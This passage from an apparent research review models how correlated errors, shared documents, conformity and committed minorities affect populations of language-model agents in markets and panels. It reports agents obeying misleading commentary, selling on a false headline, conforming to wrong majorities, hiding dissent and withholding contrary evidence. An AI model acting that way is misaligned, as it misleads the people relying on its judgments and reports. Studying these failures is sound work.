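The (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* term comes from errors that differ between agents, and it shrinks as the population grows. The ρσ² term comes from errors they share and doesn't depend on *N*, so it is a floor that adding similar agents cannot lower.

If each agent's estimate is typically $10 off, the average is typically off by:

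| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $4.36 | $7.42 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $3.30 | $7.11 |
| Unlimited | $0 | $3.16 | $7.07 |

The average of *N* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*N*. Comparing this with the formula above shows that *N* correlated agents are worth

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited population is worth two independent agents. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

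Agents that vote instead of averaging face a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, under a standard model of correlated errors, even the best way of combining votes leaves some chance of a wrong answer. By its formula, if each agent is right 70% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.4, an unlimited group is still wrong about 20% of the time, whereas it would always be right if the agents were independent.

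The floor leaves out any mistake that never varies. If every agent always overestimates by $5, the average error includes that $5. But the $5 has no effect on ρ, which measures only how errors vary together, so a population with uncorrelated errors can still be badly biased.

As with noise traders' beliefs, a shared mistake does more damage the longer it lasts. In the earlier market where every round a shared belief added $3 to the price and anchored agents removed a tenth of the gap, the price stayed $30 too high. If that shared belief had instead switched at random between adding and subtracting $3, the price would typically have been about $7 off.

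### How much language models err together

Ross and colleagues measured ρ for trading decisions. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between value and price, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per model in each scenario, then used a regression to remove the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap. The error correlation in this market is the correlation between the models in what remained.

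"Error" is a loose word for these remainders, which can include both sensible reactions to volatility and trend following. If all seven models buy more after a price rise, their remainders move together even though each model also responds to the gap.

The floor was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. The ratio implies a ρ of about 0.48, so an unlimited population of such models would be equivalent to about two independent agents. Averaging five answers from each model removed some of its random variation. Agents that each answer only once would have a higher variance and a lower ρ, but about the same floor, because the floor depends only on what the models share.

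Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whichever of the two measures of general ability Ross and colleagues used. Regressions on ability and shared provider explained about half of the variation in these correlations. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the result is probably less certain than the tests indicate.

Higher correlation doesn't necessarily raise the floor, because better models may also make smaller errors. If an upgrade doubles ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 but cuts σ² from 1 to 0.4, the floor falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The regression shows only that ρ rises with capability, not that a population of better models is less accurate.

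Sharing a provider had no significant effect on the correlation, but the test was weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four providers, so a panel of seven would include only three pairs from the same provider.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Errors were more strongly correlated between copies of the same model (0.68) than between different models (0.40). Adding copies didn't improve on a single agent's accuracy of 70.2%. Five agents reached 67.6% and forty reached 69.6%.

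Training models to give answers that people prefer seems to be one cause. Begin and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.7%.

Researchers have found similar limits in other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines panels of models that judge other models' answers. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls on 24 US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. The table applies the formula to all these results.

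| Agents | Average ρ | Independent agents they are worth | Limit for an unlimited group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Ten agents using different models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Seven trading models (Ross and colleagues) | 0.48 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Nine sentence judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten answer judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
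| Three stock pickers (Zhang) | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The numbers vary with the task, so none of them applies to language models in general. Zhang's correlation is the highest mainly because, when all three models made a call on the same stock, at least 95% of the results were unanimous Buys. The models were therefore nearly always right or wrong together, depending on whether the stock rose or fell. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were Sells, but most of these must have come when at least one other model made no call. Looking only at stocks on which all three made a call may therefore overstate how alike the models are.

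Agreement among anchored agents that share mistakes is weak evidence that they are right. Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. On that task, the panel did no better than its best member.

### When the shared belief is right, and when it is wrong

Correlated agents can still make a price more accurate. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, a single asset's value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through, and later fell to $90. Agents saw a noisy but honest signal of the value. Each time language-model traders replaced more of the noise traders, the average distance between price and value fell, for all three models tested. The models' agreement helped here because they agreed on an estimate close to the true value.

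Models with higher gap sensitivity had lower average error, as in the earlier comparison of Gemini and Claude Sonnet. Claude Haiku 4.5 was between those two on both measures, with a sensitivity of about 1.25 and an average error of 1.69. This ranking makes sense because agents that trade more per dollar of gap remove errors sooner. But three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

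This was also an easy test. The noise traders ignored value and made independent errors, so replacing them with agents that responded to the gap at all was likely to help.

In the next experiment, each agent read eight pieces of commentary every round claiming that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower estimate. The signal was as good as before, but the price now moved further from value as the share of language-model traders rose. With no noise traders left, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders.

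With neutral commentary, every order the language models placed pushed the price toward value. With the misleading commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable model in the study, pushed the price away from value more often than toward it.

An agent that believed the commentary would treat a stock worth $120 as if it were worth about $92 to $96. It would sell above that range and buy below it, as an anchored agent should. Greater gap sensitivity would bring the price to that wrong level faster.

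Suppose language-model traders tracked value perfectly when commentary was neutral, but misleading commentary raised their error to between five and seven times the noise-trader level. By a rough calculation, misleading commentary would then cancel the whole benefit if it were present 14% to 20% of the time. The traders don't track value perfectly even when commentary is neutral, so the real break-even point is lower.

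The experiment doesn't show how often agents would fall for misleading commentary in practice. It had three runs per condition, compared with five in the earlier experiment, and both experiments used only one asset. The commentary also told agents what to do, so the result partly measures obedience. The agents had no independent way to check their source, and an agent with access to the company's accounts might have rejected the commentary.

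Each market contained only one language model, so the experiment also can't show whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues expect mixing models to help little against this kind of error. They distinguish mistakes caused by a model's training from mistakes caused by circumstances all agents share. Using many models reduces the first kind, but a false report that every agent reads can still mislead them all.

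### Shared documents and crowded strategies

Sharing documents can make agents act alike, even without false information. In a workshop study, *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song (2026) varied how many documents trading agents had in common. The agents saw the same minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices, followed the same cautious risk rules and couldn't communicate. As the shared portion of their documents rose from none to all, the average correlation between their trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41.

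If we treat these trades like the errors in the earlier formula, the group can be worth at most about 2.4 independent agents, down from 25. Trades are not errors, though, and agents that all read accurate documents may be right to trade alike. But Song found that average profit didn't systematically improve, while the group's total position became more volatile. The agents traded at historical prices that they couldn't move, so the study doesn't show how their shared trades would have affected a market.

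Acting alike can also cancel the advantage of using a better model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* with the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose between two sides and the less crowded side wins. Winners gain a point and losers lose one. Eleven agents played, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest using the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of them saw which sides had won recently.

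A single Pro agent earned 0.11 points more per round than the average Flash-Lite agent. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents. With six, they earned 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite agents. The correlation between Pro agents' choices was 0.22 to 0.25, while the Flash-Lite agents' choices were almost uncorrelated.

A short calculation predicts where the advantage disappears. Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly toward one side, choosing it 53.9% of the time, and each stronger agent chooses the other side 73.7% of the time. These are Chong and colleagues' estimates from games with no Pro agents and with one. Counting a choice of one side as +1 and the other as −1, a weaker agent adds 0.078 to its side on average, and a stronger agent adds 0.474 to the opposite side. If *f* is the share of stronger agents, the two pulls balance when

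0.078 × (1 − *f*) = 0.474 × *f*

which gives a share of about 14%, or between one and two agents out of eleven. Beyond that point, the stronger agents tend to make their own side the crowded one. The measured threshold was about 13%.

The evidence is thin because the study used one pair of models and one to three runs per setting, and the single Pro agent's advantage was smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The loss with six Pro agents is more convincing, but it could happen even if they weren't good at reading the crowd, because any six agents that tend to follow the same rule will often end up in the majority of eleven.

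The minority game is also harsher than a market where stocks have a true value. It rewards agents only for differing from the majority, so no shared belief can be right for everyone. In a market with true values, many anchored agents buying an underpriced stock bring its price closer to its value, even if each earns less than it would have alone. The minority-game result is most relevant to owners who test one agent among weaker ones and expect its advantage to last once competitors use the same model.

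### False headlines and market depth

Anchored agents may also have to absorb the trades of other agents that share a mistake. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three recent models reacted to a false, unsourced headline about a company whose stock they held. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents reacted as these models had. Value traders, who always knew the stock was worth $100, bought below that price and sold above it. Wang and Saxena defined a crash as a price at least 5% below that value.

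With DeepSeek's reactions, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. These numbers apply to a thinly traded stock, and a crash takes more agents in a deeper market, where value traders buy more per dollar of mispricing and each order moves the price less. Wang and Saxena tried markets 2, 5 and 10 times as deep. At most 24% of runs crashed when they multiplied 200 agents by the same factor, and at least 96% crashed when they multiplied 300 agents by it.

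The strength required of the value traders therefore grows roughly in step with the number of agents that might act on the same false report. The table shows how often the market crashed when the researchers changed one thing at a time.

| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Value traders half as strong | 100% | 100% |
| Value traders twice as strong | 0% | 100% |
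| Three models mixed equally | 92% | 100% |
| Five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |

Mixing models hardly helped because all three tended to sell in response to the headline. Giving agents different personalities helped when there were 200 of them, because the long-term savers and value investors kept their stock. With 400 agents, enough of the others still sold to crash the market every time.

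A check on the source prevented the crash when it worked for every agent. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed. When it failed for a quarter of 800 agents, between 80% and 100% of runs crashed. About 200 agents were misled in both cases, so a check that protects three quarters of agents may be enough for a small population but far too weak for a large one.

Some of the models seemed to check the news in a limited way. Luna almost always held its stock when shown two real hoaxes, from 2013 and 2023, and usually wrote that the news needed confirmation. Gemini often recognized the 2013 hoax but sold when shown a slightly altered version, which suggests it remembered the event rather than questioned the claim.

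The simulated value traders had advantages that real anchored agents may lack. They never ran out of money, didn't read the news and couldn't be wrong about the value. If they were language-model agents reading the same headline, some would stop buying or start selling just when their buying was needed. Halving their strength would make other shocks worse too. In a separate test, a large sale from outside the population started a fall in the price, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3% with the value traders at full strength and to 31.6% at half strength.

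## Anchored minorities in discussions without a price

Many groups of AI agents have no price. In a panel that checks claims or a team that has to agree on a plan, the agents settle on an answer by seeing what the others think. No agent earns money by correcting the group, so anchored agents don't gain influence by being right, and the thresholds for markets don't apply.

In a discussion, anchored agents also can't push harder when the group is further from the truth. An anchored trader sells more as a stock becomes more overpriced, while an anchored panel member has one voice whether 60% or 99% of the panel is wrong. If the other members mainly count voices, the share of anchored members needed depends on where the group starts. An evenly split panel might reach the truth without any, but could need many once it has agreed on a false answer.

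### Conformity and an agent's own leaning

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly nine language models follow a majority. They used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from cats versus dogs to climate change believer versus skeptic. In the main experiments, they repeatedly picked one of 50 copies of a model, showed it the opinions of the other 49, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory, even of their own last answer. The agents also exchanged no reasons and earned nothing for agreeing.

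Let m be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, so m runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and pairs, this formula fits the chance that an agent picks the first opinion:

½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here β is the conformity strength and h is the model's own leaning toward the first opinion.

Suppose the first opinion is the truth, β is 2 and h is 0. An agent then picks the truth 69% of the time if 60% of the group supports it, and 92% of the time if 80% do. Because agents pick the majority opinion more often than its share of the group, the majority grows until nearly everyone agrees. When h is 0, this happens only if β is above 1. A leaning of h = 0.1 has the same effect as moving 5% of the group to the true side, so an agent in an evenly split group would pick the truth 60% of the time.

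Conformity can therefore hold a group in an opinion it would not have reached from an even split. The formula predicts that this can happen for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked this by starting groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavored. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs for which the group stayed on that side from those for which it switched to the side the model favored.

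Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose, while h tended to shrink. The wording of the prompt also changed both β and h, so their values apply to a model in a particular set-up.

### Deriving the tipping point

We now add agents that never change their answer, which researchers call committed or stubborn. An anchored agent in a discussion is committed to a verified fact, but it should change its answer if the fact changes. Let z be the number of anchored agents per ordinary agent, and let h be positive when ordinary agents lean toward the truth.

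If x is the balance of opinion among ordinary agents alone, it settles where x = tanh(β(m + h)). The balance that everyone sees also includes the anchored agents, so m = (x + z)/(1 + z). Combining the two gives

(1 + z)m − z = tanh(β(m + h))

On a graph, the left side of the equation is a straight line and the right side is an S-shaped curve. In a group that can get stuck, the two cross three times when there are few anchored agents. One crossing is a false consensus, one is a true consensus, and the middle one separates the groups that end up at each. Adding anchored agents makes the line steeper, which brings the false consensus and the dividing point closer together. The tipping point is where they meet, because beyond it only the true consensus is left.

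At that point the line just touches the curve, so their slopes are equal and 1 + z = β(1 − x²). Writing y for the size of x, this gives y = √(1 − (1 + z)/β). Putting it back into the equation gives

h = (y − z)/(1 + z) − artanh(y)/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 and z = 0.189, y is 0.637 and both terms are about 0.377, so h is 0. A group with no leaning that is stuck on a false answer therefore needs about 19 anchored agents per 100 ordinary ones, or 16% of the whole group.

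The table gives the results for other groups that start from a false consensus. Each cell shows z, then the anchored share of the whole group.

| Conformity strength β | Ordinary agents lean toward the truth (h = 0.1) | No leaning (h = 0) | They lean away from it (h = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.03 (2%) | 0.10 (9%) | 0.19 (16%) |
| 2 | 0.11 (10%) | 0.19 (16%) | 0.28 (22%) |
| 3 | 0.23 (19%) | 0.32 (24%) | 0.43 (30%) |

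With β = 2, the group needs no anchored agents once h exceeds about 0.27. At that value, an ordinary agent in an evenly split group would pick the truth about 74% of the time. With β = 3, the threshold is about 0.43, at which the same agent would pick the truth about 93% of the time.

The group tips with little warning as the share of anchored agents grows. When β = 2 and there is no leaning, about 2% of ordinary agents pick the truth with no anchored agents. This rises to 6% when 10% of the group is anchored and 12% when 15% is. Just above 16%, it jumps to about 98%. Someone who tested only 5%, 10% and 15% might wrongly conclude that anchored agents hardly matter.

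De Marzo and colleagues tested the predicted tipping points by adding committed agents to groups of 50, a few at a time. The observed tipping points matched the predictions on average but varied considerably. The equation assumes a very large group, but a small one can tip early if a few agents happen to change their answers together.

### After the anchored agents leave

The anchored agents may not have to stay once the group has tipped, because each ordinary agent then sees nearly everyone else supporting the truth and conforms. With β = 2 and h = −0.1, overturning the false consensus takes an anchored share of 22%. If all the anchored agents then leave, about 97% of the ordinary agents continue to pick the truth, even though they lean slightly against it.

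An anchored minority can change the group's answer permanently only if the group's leaning toward the false answer is weak enough. At h = −0.3, it takes an anchored share of about 35% to win the group over, and the group returns to the false answer after the anchored agents leave. De Marzo and colleagues saw both outcomes. On a question about gender, 50 agents changed sides after 35 committed agents were added, and they kept the new opinion after those agents were removed. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

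The equations don't depend on which opinion is true, so a committed minority that is wrong can overturn a true consensus. The calculation is the same, with the sign of h reversed. In the group with h = −0.1, which needed a committed minority of 22% to reach the truth, a false minority of 10% would be enough to overturn that consensus. A consensus that survives without anchored agents may therefore still be fragile.

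Anchored agents that stay give a true consensus some protection. With β = 2 and no leaning, it takes about 19 agents committed to a falsehood to overturn a true consensus among 100 ordinary agents. If ten anchored agents are still present, it takes about 24.

### Tipping points in people and language models

Researchers measured tipping points in people before language-model agents existed. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one.

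The five groups with a committed share of 21% or less kept their convention, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with a share of 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one comparison, a single extra committed person was enough to change the outcome.

This is the source of the often-quoted 25% figure. Centola and colleagues warn that it isn't universal, and their model predicts a higher threshold when people remember more past rounds. In other models of conventions, the threshold ranges from 10% to 40%.

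Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. Each agent remembered its last few rounds and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. The required share of committed agents ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 70B (sixteen in a group of 24). With Llama 3.1 70B, one convention collapsed without any committed agents.

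Most of this range comes from preferences for one name over another. Models with no initial preference between two letters can still develop one as they play. A committed minority needs fewer members if it promotes the name the group tends toward, which is the same effect as a positive h in the De Marzo formula.

The committed share needed to switch a group can differ greatly by direction. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that for one pair of words, switching a group of DeepSeek agents one way took a committed share of only 3%, while switching it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the shares were 21% and 29%. If one word in the first pair stood for a true answer and the other for a false one, the model and the group's size alone would be almost no help in estimating how many anchored agents the group needed.

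In small groups, luck in the early rounds can decide which convention wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that larger groups settle on the favored word more reliably, until the outcome is certain. It became certain at sizes from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Indirect tipping* reports that the required committed share can also rise or fall with group size before it levels off. A threshold measured with 24 agents may therefore be wrong for a deployment with thousands.

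A threshold also depends on how long the minority has to win over the others. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated a committed minority moving around a network of simple agents, without language models. In most settings the minority eventually won over everyone, so its size mainly determined how long that took. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave most of their models 30 rounds per agent to switch, so some of the minorities that failed might have succeeded with more time.

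### Who hears the anchored agents

In the tipping-point experiments with people and language models, any participant could meet or see any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on networks, using choice probabilities measured from four language models. The table shows the median committed share needed to overturn a convention when committed agents were placed at random. The favored convention is the one the model tends to settle on when any agent can meet any other.

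| Model | Convention to overturn | Everyone can meet | Four fixed neighbors each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Favored | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Favored | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Favored | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | Favored | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 26.2% | 10.2% |

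For GPT-4o and Phi-4, it took fewer committed agents to overturn either convention on the sparse network. One possible reason is that a committed agent supplies a quarter of what each of its neighbors hears, so it can convert a small neighborhood whose members then reinforce one another. The pattern isn't general, since Llama's favored convention was harder to overturn on the sparse network.

Position had a larger effect. On a network where a few agents have many connections, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they were the best connected, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were the least connected. An anchored agent that few others hear therefore has much less influence than its share of the population suggests.

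A connection also helps only if the other agent pays attention to it. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026) argue in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that a language model takes in only part of its input. They show in a simplified model that when attention is narrow, a population pools only a limited amount of information, no matter how large it grows.

### When committed agents only prevent agreement

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the idea of a tipping point. Dhayalkar measured how each of eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, revised its estimate of the probability that a claim was true after hearing one other agent's estimate. He then used these measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds.

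Making 10% of the agents stubborn moved the population's average belief by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it cut the share of runs that reached a consensus from 91% to 17% with Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of the lost agreement may come from how consensus is measured. Dhayalkar counts a consensus when the standard deviation of beliefs is below 0.12. If this includes the stubborn agents, who stay at 0.95, a population fails the test whenever all the other agents hold exactly the same belief below 0.55. The measure probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the four claims in the simulations included a true one, and Llama populations tended to accept true claims.

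The small change in the average is consistent with De Marzo and colleagues' formula. With β = 2 and no leaning, the formula puts the tipping point at an anchored share of 16%, so it predicts that a share of 10% hardly moves a group stuck on a false answer. The small change does conflict with the cases where 10% or less was enough, but several differences between the tasks could explain this.

Whether a group has a tipping point depends partly on the kind of answer its agents give. Agents that must choose between two opinions can exaggerate a small majority, which creates a tipping point, whereas agents that state a probability can move a little at a time. Suppose ordinary agents start at a probability of 20% and give equal weight to that initial view and the group's average. If 10% of the group are committed agents that always say 95%, the others settle at 27%. They settle at 33% if the committed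 share is 20%, and at 41% if it is 40%. Each additional committed agent raises the others' estimate, but the group never tips. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this pattern in language models whose beliefs follow a similar rule. The majority's average view rose smoothly as the committed share increased from 5% to 40%.

The studies also differed in how much of the group each agent saw. De Marzo's agents saw everyone's opinion at once, while Dhayalkar's heard from one neighbor per round. An agent that hears one opinion at a time can't tell which side is in the majority, so it can't exaggerate the majority's influence. In some models of this kind, even a very small committed minority eventually wins. *The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits* (2025) gives an example and contrasts it with models in which the minority must reach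 a minimum share of the group.

Hearing one neighbor at a time therefore explains why Dhayalkar's populations didn't tip suddenly, but not why the stubborn agents had so little influence. If every ordinary agent had moved halfway toward each estimate it heard, a 10% share of stubborn agents would have closed about 79% of the gap in 30 rounds. A few stubborn agents have little effect in either direction when a model's own drift is strong, as it seems to have been here. Some models drifted toward believing whatever claim they discussed, and populations of four of the eight models came to believe common myths. Others drifted away from false claims.

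Another difference is that the naming games reward agreement. An agent that keeps the old name loses points whenever it meets a committed agent, and one that switches too early loses points with everyone else. Once enough agents have switched, switching earns more points than keeping the old name. Dhayalkar's agents earned nothing for agreeing, so they had no such reason to follow others.

The stubborn agents in that study may also have been a poor test of anchoring. They appear to have rated all four claims as 95% likely to be true, but two were myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. On those two, the agents would have been a minority committed to a false belief.

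### Minorities that hold evidence

Most of these experiments test conventions or opinions. A name for a face, for example, is correct only once people agree on it, and an agent that promotes one has no evidence for it. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), another study of consensus among language models, notes that it didn't test which models are influential when a question has a correct answer. The tipping points above may therefore be a poor guide to how many anchored agents a group needs when those agents can point to a fact.

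Models resist a majority better when they know the answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model answers a question after seeing seven peers' answers. The table shows how often it went along with a wrong answer as more peers gave the correct one. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Peers who gave the correct answer | Small models (up to 4) | Medium models (7–14) | Large models (27 or more) |
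|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

People in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s became much more independent when they had a single ally. The large models also improved with the first ally, but the smaller ones gave up the wrong answer mainly when its supporters were close to being outnumbered.

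Larger models conformed less here, although they tended to conform more in De Marzo and colleagues' study. Both results can hold if larger models are more sensitive to a majority but have also learned more facts, because a strong leaning toward the right answer outweighs conformity. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. All the frontier models it tested conformed when the majority's answer was close to their own, but they hardly conformed when that answer was far-fetched. Anchored agents may therefore be needed most against plausible mistakes. In the same study, ten peers often had no more effect than five.

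Knowing the correct answer doesn't always keep an agent from joining a wrong majority. *Silent Dissent* (2026) finds that agents that give in to a wrong majority still represent the correct premise internally. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) finds that in debates over logic puzzles, majority pressure discourages agents from correcting themselves, and success depends on their willingness to overturn a wrong consensus.

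Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested groups of 6 to 24 agents on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each agent answered alone, saw how many others had chosen each option, and could then revise its answer. Groups usually ended up right or wrong according to how most of their agents started. They locked into a confident wrong consensus on 25% to 55% of the hard misconception questions and 5% to 18% of the hard science questions. In Hu's model, the dividing line between ending up right and ending up wrong is 36% to 39% of agents starting with the correct answer. Correct minorities lost 71% to 100% of the time, but there were only about 5 to 21 such cases per condition.

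Hu's figure is much higher than the 10% in the tipping-point table, but Hu's correct agents weren't anchored, so they could change their answers too. By De Marzo and colleagues' formula, with β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group with no anchored agents reaches the truth only if about 40% of its members start with the correct answer, which is close to Hu's figure. If the correct agents never change their answer, 10% is enough even when everyone else starts out wrong.

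Ordinary agents can't easily protect themselves by refusing to abandon correct answers, because they would have to know which of their answers were correct. Hu tested signals such as a model's stated confidence. Given one correct and one incorrect initial answer, the best signals identified the correct one 64% to 89% of the time. Hu estimated that preventing the collapse would require about 96%. Visible disagreement helped more, as agents abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when the panel was unanimously wrong as when it was mixed.

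Hu's agents saw only counts, so the minority couldn't explain itself. To study groups that can share evidence, psychologists use a task called a hidden profile. Everyone receives some facts that favor a wrong choice, while other facts, which together reveal the right one, are divided among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of experiments with people, which found that groups spend much more time on the facts they all know than on the others and often miss the right answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapted the task for language models, and *Consilience* reports that the models fail in many of the same ways.

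Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a correct minority can grow. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c and states the majority's answer instead. If it does, it comes to believe that answer with probability a. If it speaks up, others may reconsider, and γ measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than to the wrong one. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the correct minority by

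1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when c < γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit on c is about 55%. At those values, the minority grows by 16% per round if agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time and shrinks by 17% per round if they hide it 70% of the time.

This threshold concerns the agents' honesty rather than their number. Below it, even a very small correct minority can win. Above it, the correct view wins only if a large enough share of the group holds it at the start. The threshold exists only if agents see at least three others, because an agent that sees only one peer has no majority to hide its opinion from.

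Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on hidden-profile tasks with nine language models. They gave some agents enough evidence to solve the task alone. Each message could contain a recommendation and one private clue. The further a group's rate of hiding disagreement was above the limit, the less the group gained from discussion. Models that reason before answering spoke up more often, but they adopted the majority's view more readily in private, which kept them above the limit under every instruction. They also tended to share the evidence that supported their own answer and keep contrary evidence to themselves.

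Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forcing them to always state their own view helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other three models tested already gave the same answers in public as in private.

Evidence could reduce the required share by changing what ordinary agents believe. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, evidence would raise h, while a committed agent without evidence only adds to z. With β = 2, a fact that raised ordinary agents' chance of picking the truth in an evenly split group from 50% to 75% would end a false consensus, even if only one anchored agent supplied it. This would require every agent to see the fact and give it that much weight even when nearly everyone else disagreed.

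Where facts enter a group may therefore matter as much as how many agents hold them. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) studied networks of models that answer questions using documents only some of them have. The final share of truthful agents depended more on which agents held the documents, and on the network, than on the question's wording. Adding agents didn't reliably help. On questions where training had already given the models a strong belief in the truth, larger networks ended up with a smaller truthful share.

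## Estimating and raising the number in a deployment

A share of fact-anchored agents that stabilizes the population in one experiment often fails in another, so anyone who deploys AI agents has to estimate the share their own population needs. The estimate requires trial runs where the operator knows the truth, such as a simulated market with fixed dividends or a panel that answers questions with known answers.

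### From trial runs to a first estimate

The operator first has to choose a testable target for the population, such as "an error halves within five rounds" or "the price is typically within $5 of value". "The price stays close to value" is too vague to test. The choice matters because different targets can require very different numbers of anchored agents.

Next, the operator needs to find the signal the agents share. In a market this is usually the price, but agents may also follow a common risk score or news summary. The operator can change one input at a time for every agent and see which changes make their orders move together. A signal that the agents can't move, such as an outside news feed, can still mislead them all, but their copying can't push it further and further in one direction.

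To measure gap sensitivity, the operator then shows each agent many prices for an asset of known value and records how much the agent trades per dollar of gap between price and value. To measure the trend factor, the operator asks agents to forecast the next price while the current one is wrong, and compares the error they expect with the last error they saw.

The operator should compare the forecasts with several past price changes. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, agents' nearest-term forecast of the return was about 0.62 percentage points higher when the price had risen by an extra 1% in each of the last four periods. The latest rise accounted for a fifth of this increase, so an operator who looked only at that rise would badly underestimate trend following.

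Error correlation looks harder to measure because 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, but Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, shows that a total is enough. Applied to anchored agents, the method starts by removing the part of each agent's orders that responds to the gap. It then rescales what remains to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and adds it up across all *N* agents in each round. The square of this total averages

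*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ

With 100 agents, an average of 5,050 means ρ is 0.5. Because the method needs only totals, competing firms could measure the correlation between their agents without revealing any client's trades.

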